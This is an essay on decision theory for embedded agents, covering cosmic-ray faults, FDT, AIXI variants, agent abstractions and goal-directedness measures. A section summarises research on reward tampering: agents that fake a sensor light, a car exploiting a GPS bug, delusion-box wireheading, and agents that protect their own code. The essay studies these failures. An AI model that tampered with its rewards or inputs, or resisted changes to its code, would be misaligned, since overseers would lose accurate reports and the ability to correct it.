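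FDT avoids this difficulty because its options are outputs of the agent's decision function. A cosmic ray can change what the agent's body does, but not what the function returns. How the options are defined affects the agent's behaviour if p is above 1/2. At p = 90%, an agent that treats its physical act as the option still calculates that taking the $100 is $99 better. An agent that chooses an output or an attempt expects the ray to reverse its choice, so it aims for the $1, which is worth $79.20 more on average than aiming for the $100. A CDT agent can make the same calculation if its options are attempts, so the case doesn't favour FDT over CDT.

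FDT still requires a world model that specifies which physical processes carry out the function. *Naturalized induction* explores a version of EDT that avoids this requirement by having the agent pretend to be an abstract entity outside the physical world. The agent reasons about whatever is correlated with that entity and never has to decide which processes are running its program. But it then can't use its own absence from a possible world to rule that world out. If pressing a button would do harm in such a world, the agent never presses it, even if that world obviously contains nothing that runs its procedure.

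Herrmann offers a test for how much control an agent thinks it has. In his example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo and would rather not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. If Hyperion believes he has complete control and learns, as his last piece of information, that Artemis will join, his probability of fighting should fall to zero. If he believes he has no control, it should not change. In the cosmic ray problem, learning that the $100 is the better choice can raise an agent's probability of taking it only to 1 − p, so the agent has partial control over the act. The test concerns the agent's beliefs about itself, so an agent with a fault it doesn't know about can still pass.

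### Models of agents that the world can alter

The standard mathematical models of learning agents leave out faults of this kind. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) instead use a model in which a hidden state s, containing facts about the agent that it doesn't know, can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent's world model also assigns probabilities to its own future actions. An EDT agent evaluates an action a using P(s | a), while a CDT agent uses P(s). If s records whether a cosmic ray has struck, this is how the two theories differ in the cosmic ray problem. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability. This keeps the conditional probabilities defined, but an agent that gives itself a 1% chance of intending to take the $100 can still take the $1.

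EDT has two natural versions when an agent makes several choices in a row. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as new evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting damage, and believes that it takes the $100 half the time if damaged and 5% of the time if not. It is considering a plan to take the $100 on each of the next three days, and damage would mean a $1,000 bill on the first day. When working out the first day's bill, the action-evidential agent puts the probability of damage at about 1%, so it expects to pay about $10. The policy-evidential agent counts all three planned choices as evidence, which raises the probability to about 50% and the expected bill to about $500. Everitt and colleagues find only one natural version of CDT, because a CDT agent doesn't treat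 an action it is considering as evidence about the hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues note that an environment that contains an agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent doesn't take the actions it planned. But they assume that the agent's model is accurate in the relevant ways and study only how the agent should plan. Their theory therefore covers an agent's uncertainty about itself better than actual corruption of its algorithm.

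In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) begin with AIXI, which assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside the world, so none can represent a fault that changes its next action. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which models actions and observations as a single sequence that the same rules could explain. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's past actions well, so joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, much as an EDT agent does.

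This change can prevent the agent from learning a very simple pattern. Suppose it outputs 0 or 1 each round and then receives the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to every reward matching its action falls towards zero as the rounds continue. Under AIXI's usual model, this probability always stays above some positive number.

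An adversary has to choose those actions, and no computer could generate the sequence. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so the result doesn't show that it would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a standard adjustment, which makes the model's probabilities sum to 1, lets the model eventually predict any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions joint AIXI takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises the further concern that joint AIXI's own behaviour is probably too hard to compute to be among the processes its model covers.

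Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is a better approach. It uses a special oracle so that the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat changes that improved its own reasoning. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go furthest by modeling the agent as just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

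### Integrity as a means or an end

Everitt and colleagues measure success by utility, and Wyeth and Hutter measure it by reward. An agent in either model has reason to protect its computation only if a fault would lower its score. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent that intends to take the $100 loses $1,099 if a fault occurs, which is the $99 difference between the sums plus $1,000 for the check-up. If p is 1 in 1,000, a shield that blocks all rays is worth up to $1.10. In general, protection is worth buying when its price is less than the loss from a fault multiplied by the reduction in the probability of a fault.

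The agent could also run its program three times and follow the majority. If each run fails independently with probability p, the final choice is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million. When one run fails, the vote still produces the right choice. The agent still has integrity in that case if integrity only requires the right outputs, but arguably not if it requires every step to go as intended. An agent that treats integrity as a means has no reason to care about this distinction.

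An agent that values integrity for its own sake will pay more. If it considers a fault as bad as losing an extra $10,000, the shield is worth up to $11.10. If integrity is an absolute requirement for winning, the agent would pay any price to reduce the risk, even the whole $100 to go from one in a million to one in two million. No physical process is free of risk, so such an agent could spend everything it has on protection. A defender could require only that the risk stay below some limit, but would then need a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on what faults cost.

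The two views also disagree about lucky faults. Suppose a bug makes an agent choose the $1, but a cosmic ray makes it take the $100 and no check-up is necessary. The agent has gained $99 if integrity is only a means, but it is worse off if integrity is an end worth more than $99. Preserving the intended program is useful only to the extent that the program chooses well, and the reset that the damaged agent wants in Soares and Fallenstein's example would restore a program that almost always chooses the worse action.

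In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man fears that the robber will kill the whole family even if he opens it. He takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, and tells the robber that he loves his children and so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little reason to stay. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

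If integrity is a means, it is easy to explain why the man gives up control of his reasoning for a while: doing so gives his family the best chance of survival. If integrity is an absolute condition of winning, he fails as soon as the drug takes effect, even if everyone survives, which is very hard to accept. A defender could reply that the condition applies only to the decision to take the drug, which the man made while his reasoning was intact. But the condition would then allow an agent to destroy its own reasoning whenever it had properly decided to. It is more plausible to give integrity a limited value that his children's lives easily outweigh.

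Yudkowsky and Soares discuss another of Parfit's cases, in which an agent can do well without giving up its reasoning. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Agents that follow CDT or EDT wouldn't pay after arriving, so they expect to lose $990,000. An agent that would pay expects to lose only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A CDT agent should therefore be willing to give up almost $980,000 for a device that would force it to pay. An FDT agent pays without the device, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act. But the robber, unlike the driver, can't tell how the man would decide. He sees only how the man behaves, so even a man who follows FDT might need the drug.

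The robbery rules out integrity as an absolute condition, but it doesn't show that integrity has no value of its own. To test whether it does, suppose the man is such a good actor that pretending to be irrational would work as well as taking the drug, and that the drug is free and has no other effects. Someone who treats integrity only as a means should be indifferent between the two. Most people would probably rather pretend, but they may be worrying about what they would do while drugged, which the example is supposed to exclude. Their preference is only weak evidence that integrity matters for its own sake.

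## Whether the system can be described as a maximiser

Under Wentworth's third candidate definition of success, a system succeeds if we can validly describe it as maximising utility. This doesn't require any particular program, so an agent could swap one sorting method for another, or rewrite most of its code, and still succeed.

Wentworth develops the idea in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. A running program consists of loops, function calls and arithmetic. When we call it an agent, we ignore these details and keep only a statement of the form "for each input, the output is whatever maximises this objective". Wentworth calls this simplified description an agent abstraction and asks when it is valid.

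### When a simplified description is valid

An abstraction discards information about a system but still supports reliable predictions. In an example from *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, nobody can track every particle in a gas, but the number of particles and their average energy are enough to predict its pressure very precisely. A street map of New York omits potholes and water mains but still gives distances reliably. An abstraction is therefore valid only for some questions.

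Wentworth's definition is that the high-level description of a part must contain all the information about that part that matters far away. Astronomers treat a distant star as a single point with a mass, a position and a momentum, because the churning of its plasma usually makes no difference from a distance. Put another way, the low-level details of separate parts must be independent given the high-level variables. If L₁ and L₂ are the details of two stars, and H₁ and H₂ are their high-level descriptions, then

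P(L₂ | L₁, H₁, H₂) = P(L₂ | H₁, H₂)

Once we know both stars' masses, positions and momenta, the interior of one tells us nothing more about the interior of the other.

We can check this by making the same prediction in two ways. Suppose an astronomer has detailed data about one star and wants to know what they imply about another. She can go through the high-level model in three steps:

1. Use the data to work out the first star's mass, position and momentum.
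2. Use those to predict the second star's mass, position and momentum.
3. Use that prediction to revise her detailed picture of the second star.

If the abstraction is valid, she gets the same result as she would by reasoning directly from the details of one star to those of the other. If solar flares on the first star helped her predict flares on the second, the direct method would give a better prediction and the check would fail. Only a systematic correlation invalidates the abstraction; flares can still coincide by chance, just as two independent dice sometimes show the same number. The point-mass description also stops working if the stars come close enough for tidal forces to tear them apart.

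The same test could settle where an agent ends and its environment begins. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth points out that physics contains no fundamental barrier between the two. He thinks the boundary of an agent is the boundary of an abstraction, so we should draw it wherever it makes the abstraction valid.

### Two copies of one program

Suppose two instances of the same program play the twin prisoner's dilemma. If we treat the first instance as the system and describe it as a maximiser, we leave out how it calculates. But the second instance calculates in exactly the same way, so the details we left out carry information about the second instance, which is outside the system.

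For example, suppose an observer thinks the program is equally likely to use insertion sort or merge sort. She inspects the first instance, finds merge sort, and reasons directly that the second instance must use it too. If she relies instead on the high-level model, she stays at 50% for the second instance, because the model includes only what she already knew, that each instance maximises a certain objective. The check fails, and in Wentworth's terms the abstraction leaks. He compares the instances to two animals of the same species, which may be doing different things but whose genomes contain information about each other.

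If we draw one box around both instances and their source code, the details they share are inside it and no longer connect separate parts of the model. So only the pair could be a maximiser here. The instances always produce the same output, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and a pair that maximises money cooperates. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent's program, the box must include that copy too.

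An FDT agent also cooperates, because FDT's rule is to choose as if setting the output of every copy. Wentworth's argument starts instead from a factual question about which descriptions are accurate, and the joint choice is supposed to follow from the answer.

But the description alone doesn't make the pair cooperate. Two copies of a CDT agent both defect. A box around one copy leaks, and the system in a box around both doesn't maximise the pair's money, since each copy would have been richer if both had cooperated. By Wentworth's standard they have failed, but this gives them a reason to cooperate only if they already want to be describable as a maximiser. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* accepts that the system inside the box must really maximise something, and that we can't put a box around every instance of an arbitrary script and call the result an agent.

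### Why hidden details should matter

The payoffs in the dilemma depend on what the instances do, not on how they calculate. Drawing a box around one instance leads to wrong answers only to questions about how the two instances' internal details are correlated, and an agent that wants money has no obvious reason to ask those questions. Wentworth raises this objection himself and considers it the main weakness in his approach.

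Wentworth tentatively replies that an agent should treat its own output as unknown, because agents that know too much about their own choices run into the kind of trouble that produces spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Such an agent can still know that both instances have the same code, and can infer from this that their outputs will match. He calls the reply hand-wavy and admits that he doesn't yet see why this kind of validity matters.

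On this reply, shared structure matters because it is evidence of shared behaviour, but programs can share structure without behaving alike. Suppose two rival chess programs use the same sorting library. A bug in one copy of the library is evidence of a bug in the other, so a box around either program leaks, but this doesn't show that the two opponents choose their moves together. We could fix the leak by adding to the description that both programs use this library, since their remaining details may well be independent. The same fix works for the copies in the dilemma. If the high-level description includes their source code, neither instance's structure reveals anything more about the other's, and separate boxes no longer leak. The argument for a joint box therefore depends on a rule that an agent abstraction may mention the objective but not the code. Wentworth includes this rule in his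 definition, but it needs a separate defence.

Programs can also behave alike without sharing structure. Wentworth mentions convergent evolution, in which two systems come to perform the same function although their internal details are uncorrelated. A separate box around each would then be valid, so his argument gives no reason to treat them as choosing together. FDT would still recommend cooperating, because both systems compute the same function. Wentworth defers here to Demski, who has argued that decision theory should concern behaviour that is correlated for a reason, not whether two agents happen to have the same code. An environment that favours the same behaviour in both systems could be such a reason. If Demski is right, correlations between internal details are only a rough guide to the correlations that matter, which FDT is meant to model directly.

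### Choosing from the inside

One commenter on the essay objected that choice is inherently first-personal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is about someone who already faces options. To apply it to another system, we have to guess how the options look from that system's point of view. The five-and-ten problem also concerns a "you" who can take either sum of money. A physical description of the room contains no "you", and if the physics is deterministic, only one of the sums will ever be taken. The commenter thinks it may be impossible to reconcile the first-personal and physical descriptions unless physics itself is first-personal.

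Wentworth replied that the first-person viewpoint is largely what he has been trying to remove. He hopes to explain utility maximisation as a result of selection. In the AXRP interview, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming onward while the concentration rises and tumbling into a random new direction when it falls. Biologists say that it gathers information and pursues a goal, although their detailed models contain only chemistry. Evolution favours organisms that use resources efficiently, so a general theorem might show that such organisms come to behave like maximisers. An observer could confirm this without taking the bacterium's point of view.

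Such a theorem would explain why there are maximisers, but it wouldn't help someone who has to choose. A person facing Newcomb's boxes can't find out which description of her is valid before acting on it, because which one is valid depends partly on which boxes she takes. She would also need a rule telling her to make a particular description valid.

### Rocks and thermostats

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else. A rock then maximises utility by lying still, so Wentworth's condition is trivial unless something rules such descriptions out.

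*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent on this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They turn the idea into an experimental procedure and illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it heads left, the probability is 30%. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese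 starts heading left.

Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, its movements no longer affect where it ends up. A mouse that moves to get the cheese should then stop responding to changes in where the cheese is. In the second, its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The same mouse should then also stop responding to changes in how slippery the ice is. If it does, the cheese was its goal and its position was only a means of getting it.

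A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Whether we find an agent therefore depends on how much we count as part of the system. It also depends on which variables we include, since a model that omits the cheese would make the mouse's position look like its goal.

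Kenton and colleagues' procedure divides systems into agents differently from Wentworth's argument. It merges a person and a robot into one agent if they have exactly the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. Wentworth counts two instances as one agent because they share code, even if each wants money only for itself. The proof that the procedure finds the right agents also assumes that each agent gives its best response to what the others do. In the twins' dilemma the best response is to defect, so the proof doesn't cover twins who cooperate.

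MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

E[ln P(action | best-fitting maximiser)] − ln(1/n)

where E is the average over what the system actually does. The model maximiser chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents its competence, and we set it to whatever value predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

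Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

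The rock can do only one thing, so its score can't exceed ln 1 = 0. A thermostat that chooses between heating and cooling, and always picks the one that makes the room comfortable, scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. If someone swaps its wires so that it always makes the room less comfortable, it still scores 0.69, because the formula gives perfect minimisers and perfect maximisers the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would make the rewired thermostat's score negative.

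Measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes, rather than towards the system's own actions, avoids the trivial utility functions. If actions counted, any system that never acts at random would get the highest possible score. Success at an easier goal also earns a lower score. In a small simulated world, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four, because more policies do well on the larger goal by accident.

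The two criteria give different results for the thermostat because MacDermott and colleagues score what a system does in its usual conditions, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do in others. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their scores may not carry over to new conditions. But they object that the earlier test requires someone to label certain variables as adjustable settings of the environment, and that without these labels the same causal model may contain no agent.

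Wentworth could use either criterion to exclude the rock, but neither tests whether a box leaks. A thermostat from a production line has the same circuit as thousands of others, so by his definition a box around just one of them leaks, even though "it keeps the room comfortable" predicts its behaviour perfectly.

### Replacing "optimal" with "valid"

The proposal would let us ask when an agent abstraction validly describes a system, rather than what an agent should do or when a procedure performs optimally. A designer who wants the procedure to perform well more often would then look for ways to make the abstraction valid in more situations. The advantage is that people who disagree about what is rational can still agree on whether the details of one part of a system help to predict the details of another.

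They also have to agree on what "maximises" means. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* states that the approach fixes a notion of optimality in advance, when it defines the agent abstraction. To call an output the best, we need a list of possible outputs and an account of what would follow from each. In the twins' dilemma, that account determines whether cooperating or defecting counts as best. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* requires the hypothetical cases in an agent's model to correspond to those in the world, but it leaves the treatment of copies to a later decision theory. A causal theorist and a defender of FDT could therefore each define an agent abstraction that suits their own theory.

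The notion chosen in advance may also be too narrow. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth discusses an ideal financial market, from which nobody can extract a sure profit. The market doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility, although there are standard arguments that such a system must. Suppose its traders together go from holding 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares to holding 150 of each. They might then be willing to exchange Apple for Google at one to one or at two to one, depending on the earlier trades, because those trades affect how wealth is divided among them. A utility function over the market's total holdings would allow only one rate. Wentworth concludes that the theory of ideal agents needs revising because it leaves out a system that nobody can exploit.

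## Utility function, world model or constraint

Wentworth was unsure whether a concern for accuracy or integrity belongs in an agent's utility function or in its world model. It could also be a constraint that rules out some plans before the agent compares the rest. Or the agent might have no separate concern for either, and look after its model and its program only because they help it achieve its other goals. These options lead to different behaviour even in a very simple case.

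### One sensor, four agents

An agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its thermometer is broken. It can give up 2 units of utility for a repair that always works. The agent will get 10 units from everything else it does, whether or not the thermometer works.

If the agent values the repair only for its effects, it doesn't pay, because it would end up with 8 units instead of 10.

Now suppose the agent's utility function gives a working thermometer 5 units. Doing nothing is worth 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12, and repairing is worth 8 + 5 = 13, so the agent repairs. It would sacrifice up to 3 units for the repair.

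Suppose instead that the agent's model assumes that the thermometer works. The agent then sees nothing to repair. This is true even if it also values a working thermometer at 5, since it expects 15 units if it does nothing and 13 if it pays. (An agent that plans by inference could make a different assumption, that the thermometer will work afterwards, and ask which action is then probable. With equal priors, it would favour repairing by 2.5 to 1.)

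Finally, suppose the agent accepts only plans under which the thermometer is certain to work. Doing nothing doesn't guarantee this, so the agent repairs the thermometer, and would do so even if the repair took all 10 units.

| Where the concern enters | Repairs for 2? | Highest price | What the agent trades away |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Nowhere, except through effects | No | 0 | The thermometer, for any saving |
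| Utility function, worth 5 | Yes | 3 | The thermometer, for a saving of more than 3 |
| World model, as a certainty | No | 0 | The thermometer, without realising it |
| Constraint on plans | Yes | 10 | Everything else, to keep the thermometer working |

The agents also differ when the thermometer is useful. Suppose the agent must later choose between heating and cooling a room, and gets a further 10 units only if it chooses correctly. Hot and cold are equally likely, and a broken thermometer gives random readings. Following the reading is worth 10 units if the thermometer works and 5 on average if it doesn't. Without a repair, the overall average is 7, so the repair adds 3 units, and the agent that cares only about effects now chooses to make it.

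The agent with the extra 5 units in its utility function would pay up to 6, twice what the better decision is worth. That is a mistake if the agent wants the thermometer only as a means, but reasonable if it also wants the thermometer as an end. The agent that assumes the thermometer works still refuses to pay. It expects 10 units from the later choice but gets 7 on average.

### Rewards for a good reading

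A designer who puts the thermometer into the utility function has to say how the agent recognises a working one. Suppose the thermometer has a light that is green when the thermometer works, and the designer attaches the 5 units to seeing green. The agent can tape green film over the light for 0.1 units. It chooses the film because that is worth 14.9, while the repair is worth 13. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

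Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use an imaginary device called a delusion box to study the problem. The box can change each observation from the world before the agent receives it, and the agent writes the box's program.

Ring and Orseau's first agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and that reward is its utility. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently confident that the box exists.

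A second agent checks its observations for signs that it has reached a goal. It will use the box to produce those signs if that is quicker than reaching the goal.

A third agent has a utility function that rewards accuracy, giving 1 unit each time the agent correctly predicts its next observation. The agent can predict a sequence it has programmed itself more easily than it can predict the world, so it programs a simple one and stops looking at anything else, which makes its predictions perfect but teaches it nothing about its surroundings.

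Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. Its utility is higher the more hypotheses its observations rule out, and observations it produced itself can't rule out many. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, not full proofs. Because the agent's utility depends only on information, its design is little help in building agents with other goals.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Their survival agent gets 1 unit at every step on which its original code is intact, which is Wentworth's second condition written as a utility function. In some environments, this agent stops exploring. If it loses its code for a single step whenever it takes a certain action, it eventually avoids that action for good, so it never finds out if the action later becomes safe.

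A reward-seeking agent can end up with the same priorities. In a special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the box guarantees a reward of 1 for as long as the agent's program keeps running. To maximise its reward, the agent then only needs to keep its program intact, so its best strategy is the same as the survival agent's, even though survival is not its goal.

### Utility defined on the model

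Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, blames these failures on defining utility functions in terms of observations. He proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment, then calculate utility from the state of the environment according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but judges to be reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not change his judgement, because he knows it is a film.

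If the 5 units depend on the thermometer's condition in the agent's model, buying green film is a waste of money. The agent knows that it put the film there, so it still thinks there is a 60% chance that the thermometer is broken. Buying the film is worth 9.9 + 0.4 × 5 = 11.9, which is less than the value of doing nothing. Hibbard stresses that the model must account for the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent couldn't allow for its own interference.

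Hibbard tests the proposal in a small world with three variables that follow a repeating pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. The agent observes two variables and gets 1 unit whenever it correctly names the third. It can overwrite its observations, but he proves that an agent with the right model won't, because its guesses would get worse. In a simpler case, suppose a switch has a 1% chance of changing position at each step. An agent that saw its position one step ago is right 99% of the time, but one that last looked 50 steps ago is right only about 68% of the time.

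This gives the agent a reason to keep its senses working without giving accuracy any utility of its own. Hibbard acknowledges that the reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model places no extra value on further observation. He relies on two examples and doesn't prove that such agents never deceive themselves.

Someone also has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has a model of the world. A utility function might give 1 unit when John Smith is healthy, but the agent must then find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. If it finds no match, it has no goal, and if it finds the wrong match, it pursues the wrong goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but points out that a bad model can also cause simpler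 disasters, such as a person shooting himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Fixed beliefs and strict limits

Suppose the thermometer reads 40°C indoors in January. Before the reading, the agent thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the room was that hot and a 1% chance that the thermometer was faulty. A faulty thermometer would show 40°C one time in ten, so a fault is now about ten times as likely as a hot room. But an agent that gives faults zero probability must conclude that the room is hot, and it may open all the windows. Bayes's rule can't raise a probability of zero, so no reading will make this agent suspect the thermometer.

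While doing a calculation, an agent can often sensibly assume that an instrument such as a thermometer works. This is safe if the agent can drop the assumption when the results become too strange, but then its full model must give faults some probability. That probability is an ordinary belief about the thermometer, and it gives the agent no reason to care about a fault.

A constraint gives the agent a reason to act, and the agent won't break it for any amount of utility. FixDT uses accuracy as a constraint. The limit is hard to set because no repair is perfectly reliable. Suppose the agent requires a 95% chance that the thermometer works. One plan brings 1,000 units of utility and a 94.9% chance, while another brings 1 unit and a 95% chance. The agent must choose the second plan and give up 999 units for a tenth of a percentage point. If its utility function instead valued a working thermometer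 at 5 units, that difference would be worth only 0.005 units.

The limit's effect also depends on what the agent applies it to. If the agent has ten instruments that fail independently and requires each to have at least a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work may be as low as about 60%.

Nozick's lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) explain why someone might adopt a strict rule. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again makes each cigarette stand for all the later ones. If she breaks the rule once, she has less reason to expect that she will keep it next time, and she may try less hard. Similarly, an agent might save 2 units by skipping a useless repair, but if this made it skip the next 20 useful ones, each of which costs 2 and brings 3, it would lose 20 units. Nozick also warns against resolving never to break any principle, because that would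 make even the smallest lapse very harmful.

This is a good defence of strict rules for agents prone to temptation. But it justifies those rules by their effects, so it gives no reason to keep one when breaking it really would do no further harm.

### Writing the concern into the outcomes

When we value a working thermometer at 5 units, we treat "10 units and a working thermometer" as a different outcome from "10 units and a broken thermometer". Philosophers often defend expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes in this way.

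The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A person first chooses between a certain 100 million francs and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain money in the first choice and the 500 million gamble in the second. No utility function over amounts of money allows both preferences, because the options in the first choice are the same as those in the second except that each has an added 89% chance of 100 million.

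Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has 1 and 500 million has 1.2. In Allais's first choice, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.01, which is higher than that of the certain 100 million. In the second, the larger prize has the higher expected utility, 0.12 against 0.11. But someone who takes the first gamble and gets nothing will regret turning down a certain fortune. If we treat "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome with a utility of −2, the first gamble is worth only 0.99. Taking the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second then maximises expected utility both times.

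Any choice can maximise expected utility if we can always add another outcome, just as a rock can be said to maximise utility by lying still. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this complaint to earlier decision theorists, including Amos Tversky, who wrote that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty". The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

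Baccelli and Mongin think such limits miss the main faults. The redescription of Allais's problem is incomplete, because a person who takes the certain 100 million may also regret missing the 500 million. It also saves the theory trivially, because once the outcomes have different labels, the principle that Allais challenged no longer applies to the two choices and so can't explain them. And it ignores the detailed theories of regret that economists have developed. Baccelli and Mongin recommend testing each redescription by working it out within such a theory. When they do this for Allais's problem, they find they can keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

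In the reply *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz calls the dispute largely verbal. Economists who want to predict what people buy define utility over material goods, so their theory makes definite predictions that can fail. Philosophers usually want a general account of how to pursue any goals, so they define utility over everything an agent cares about. Schwarz also rejects Broome's limit. Someone who pays to get an outcome she irrationally prefers has a faulty preference, but she acts exactly as she should given that preference.

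The two views describe the first repair differently. Under Broome's rule, the agent that gives up 2 units violates expected utility theory if it is irrational to want a working thermometer that makes no difference to anything else. On Schwarz's view, the agent follows the theory but may have a foolish desire. On either view, the formula doesn't settle whether accuracy is worth wanting for its own sake.

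The charge of emptiness is correct if we may choose a new utility function for every decision, but it is much weaker if we have to keep the same one. An agent that values a working thermometer at 5 must pay 2.50 for the repair and refuse to pay 3.50. If it later learns that the thermometer is certainly broken, it must be willing to pay up to 5. If it does otherwise, we were wrong about its utility function.

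### Symbolic utility

Nozick suggests that some concerns need their own term, which he calls symbolic utility. He thinks that when an act stands for something a person values, some of that value passes to the act. For example, a person may fight a duel to defend her honour, or wash her hands to feel free of guilt, although neither act causes what it stands for.

He adds this to a proposal about Newcomb's problem. Few people who take both boxes would still do so if the clear box held only $1, and few who take one box would still do so if it held $900,000. Nozick concludes that nobody fully trusts either argument, and that both CDT and EDT deserve some weight. In his book *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick combines them with symbolic utility in a weighted sum:

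Decision-value = W₁ × causal expected utility + W₂ × evidential expected utility + W₃ × symbolic utility

Without the symbolic term, the other two weights can be set to add up to 1. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the clear box holds X dollars, one-boxing then has the higher decision-value when W₂ × $980,000 is greater than X. With equal weights, the agent takes one box if X is below $490,000. In the usual problem, where X is $1,000, a weight of just over 0.1% for EDT is enough. A weighted sum therefore tends to favour the theory on which more is at stake, even if the agent gives that theory very little weight.

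Nozick keeps symbolic utility separate because it doesn't obey an expected value formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may not symbolise the goal at all. He thinks certainty can also have symbolic value, which might help explain the choices people often make in the Allais paradox.

Repairing a useless thermometer might have symbolic utility for someone who sees herself as a careful observer, because the act expresses her care. This differs from valuing a working thermometer. A failed attempt would still express her care, while a neighbour's secret repair would not, even though the thermometer would then work.

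People may keep performing a symbolic act after they learn that it does harm, so Nozick recommends looking for another act with nearly the same meaning and better effects. He admits that no one has yet developed a detailed theory of symbolic utility. Someone who accepts Schwarz's broad notion of an outcome could do without the extra term by including the act's meaning and risks in each outcome. Nozick's examples are good evidence that people care about meaning and risk, but not that expected utility theory can't account for them.

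### Separating value from probability

An agent will pay at most 3 units to repair the thermometer. It may think the thermometer is broken with a probability of 60% and value a working one at 5 units, or it may use 30% and 10. Both pairs multiply to 3, so an observer can't tell from the payment alone which one the agent uses. Nozick wonders in a footnote whether we could learn something by studying probability times utility as a single quantity, "importance", before separating the two.

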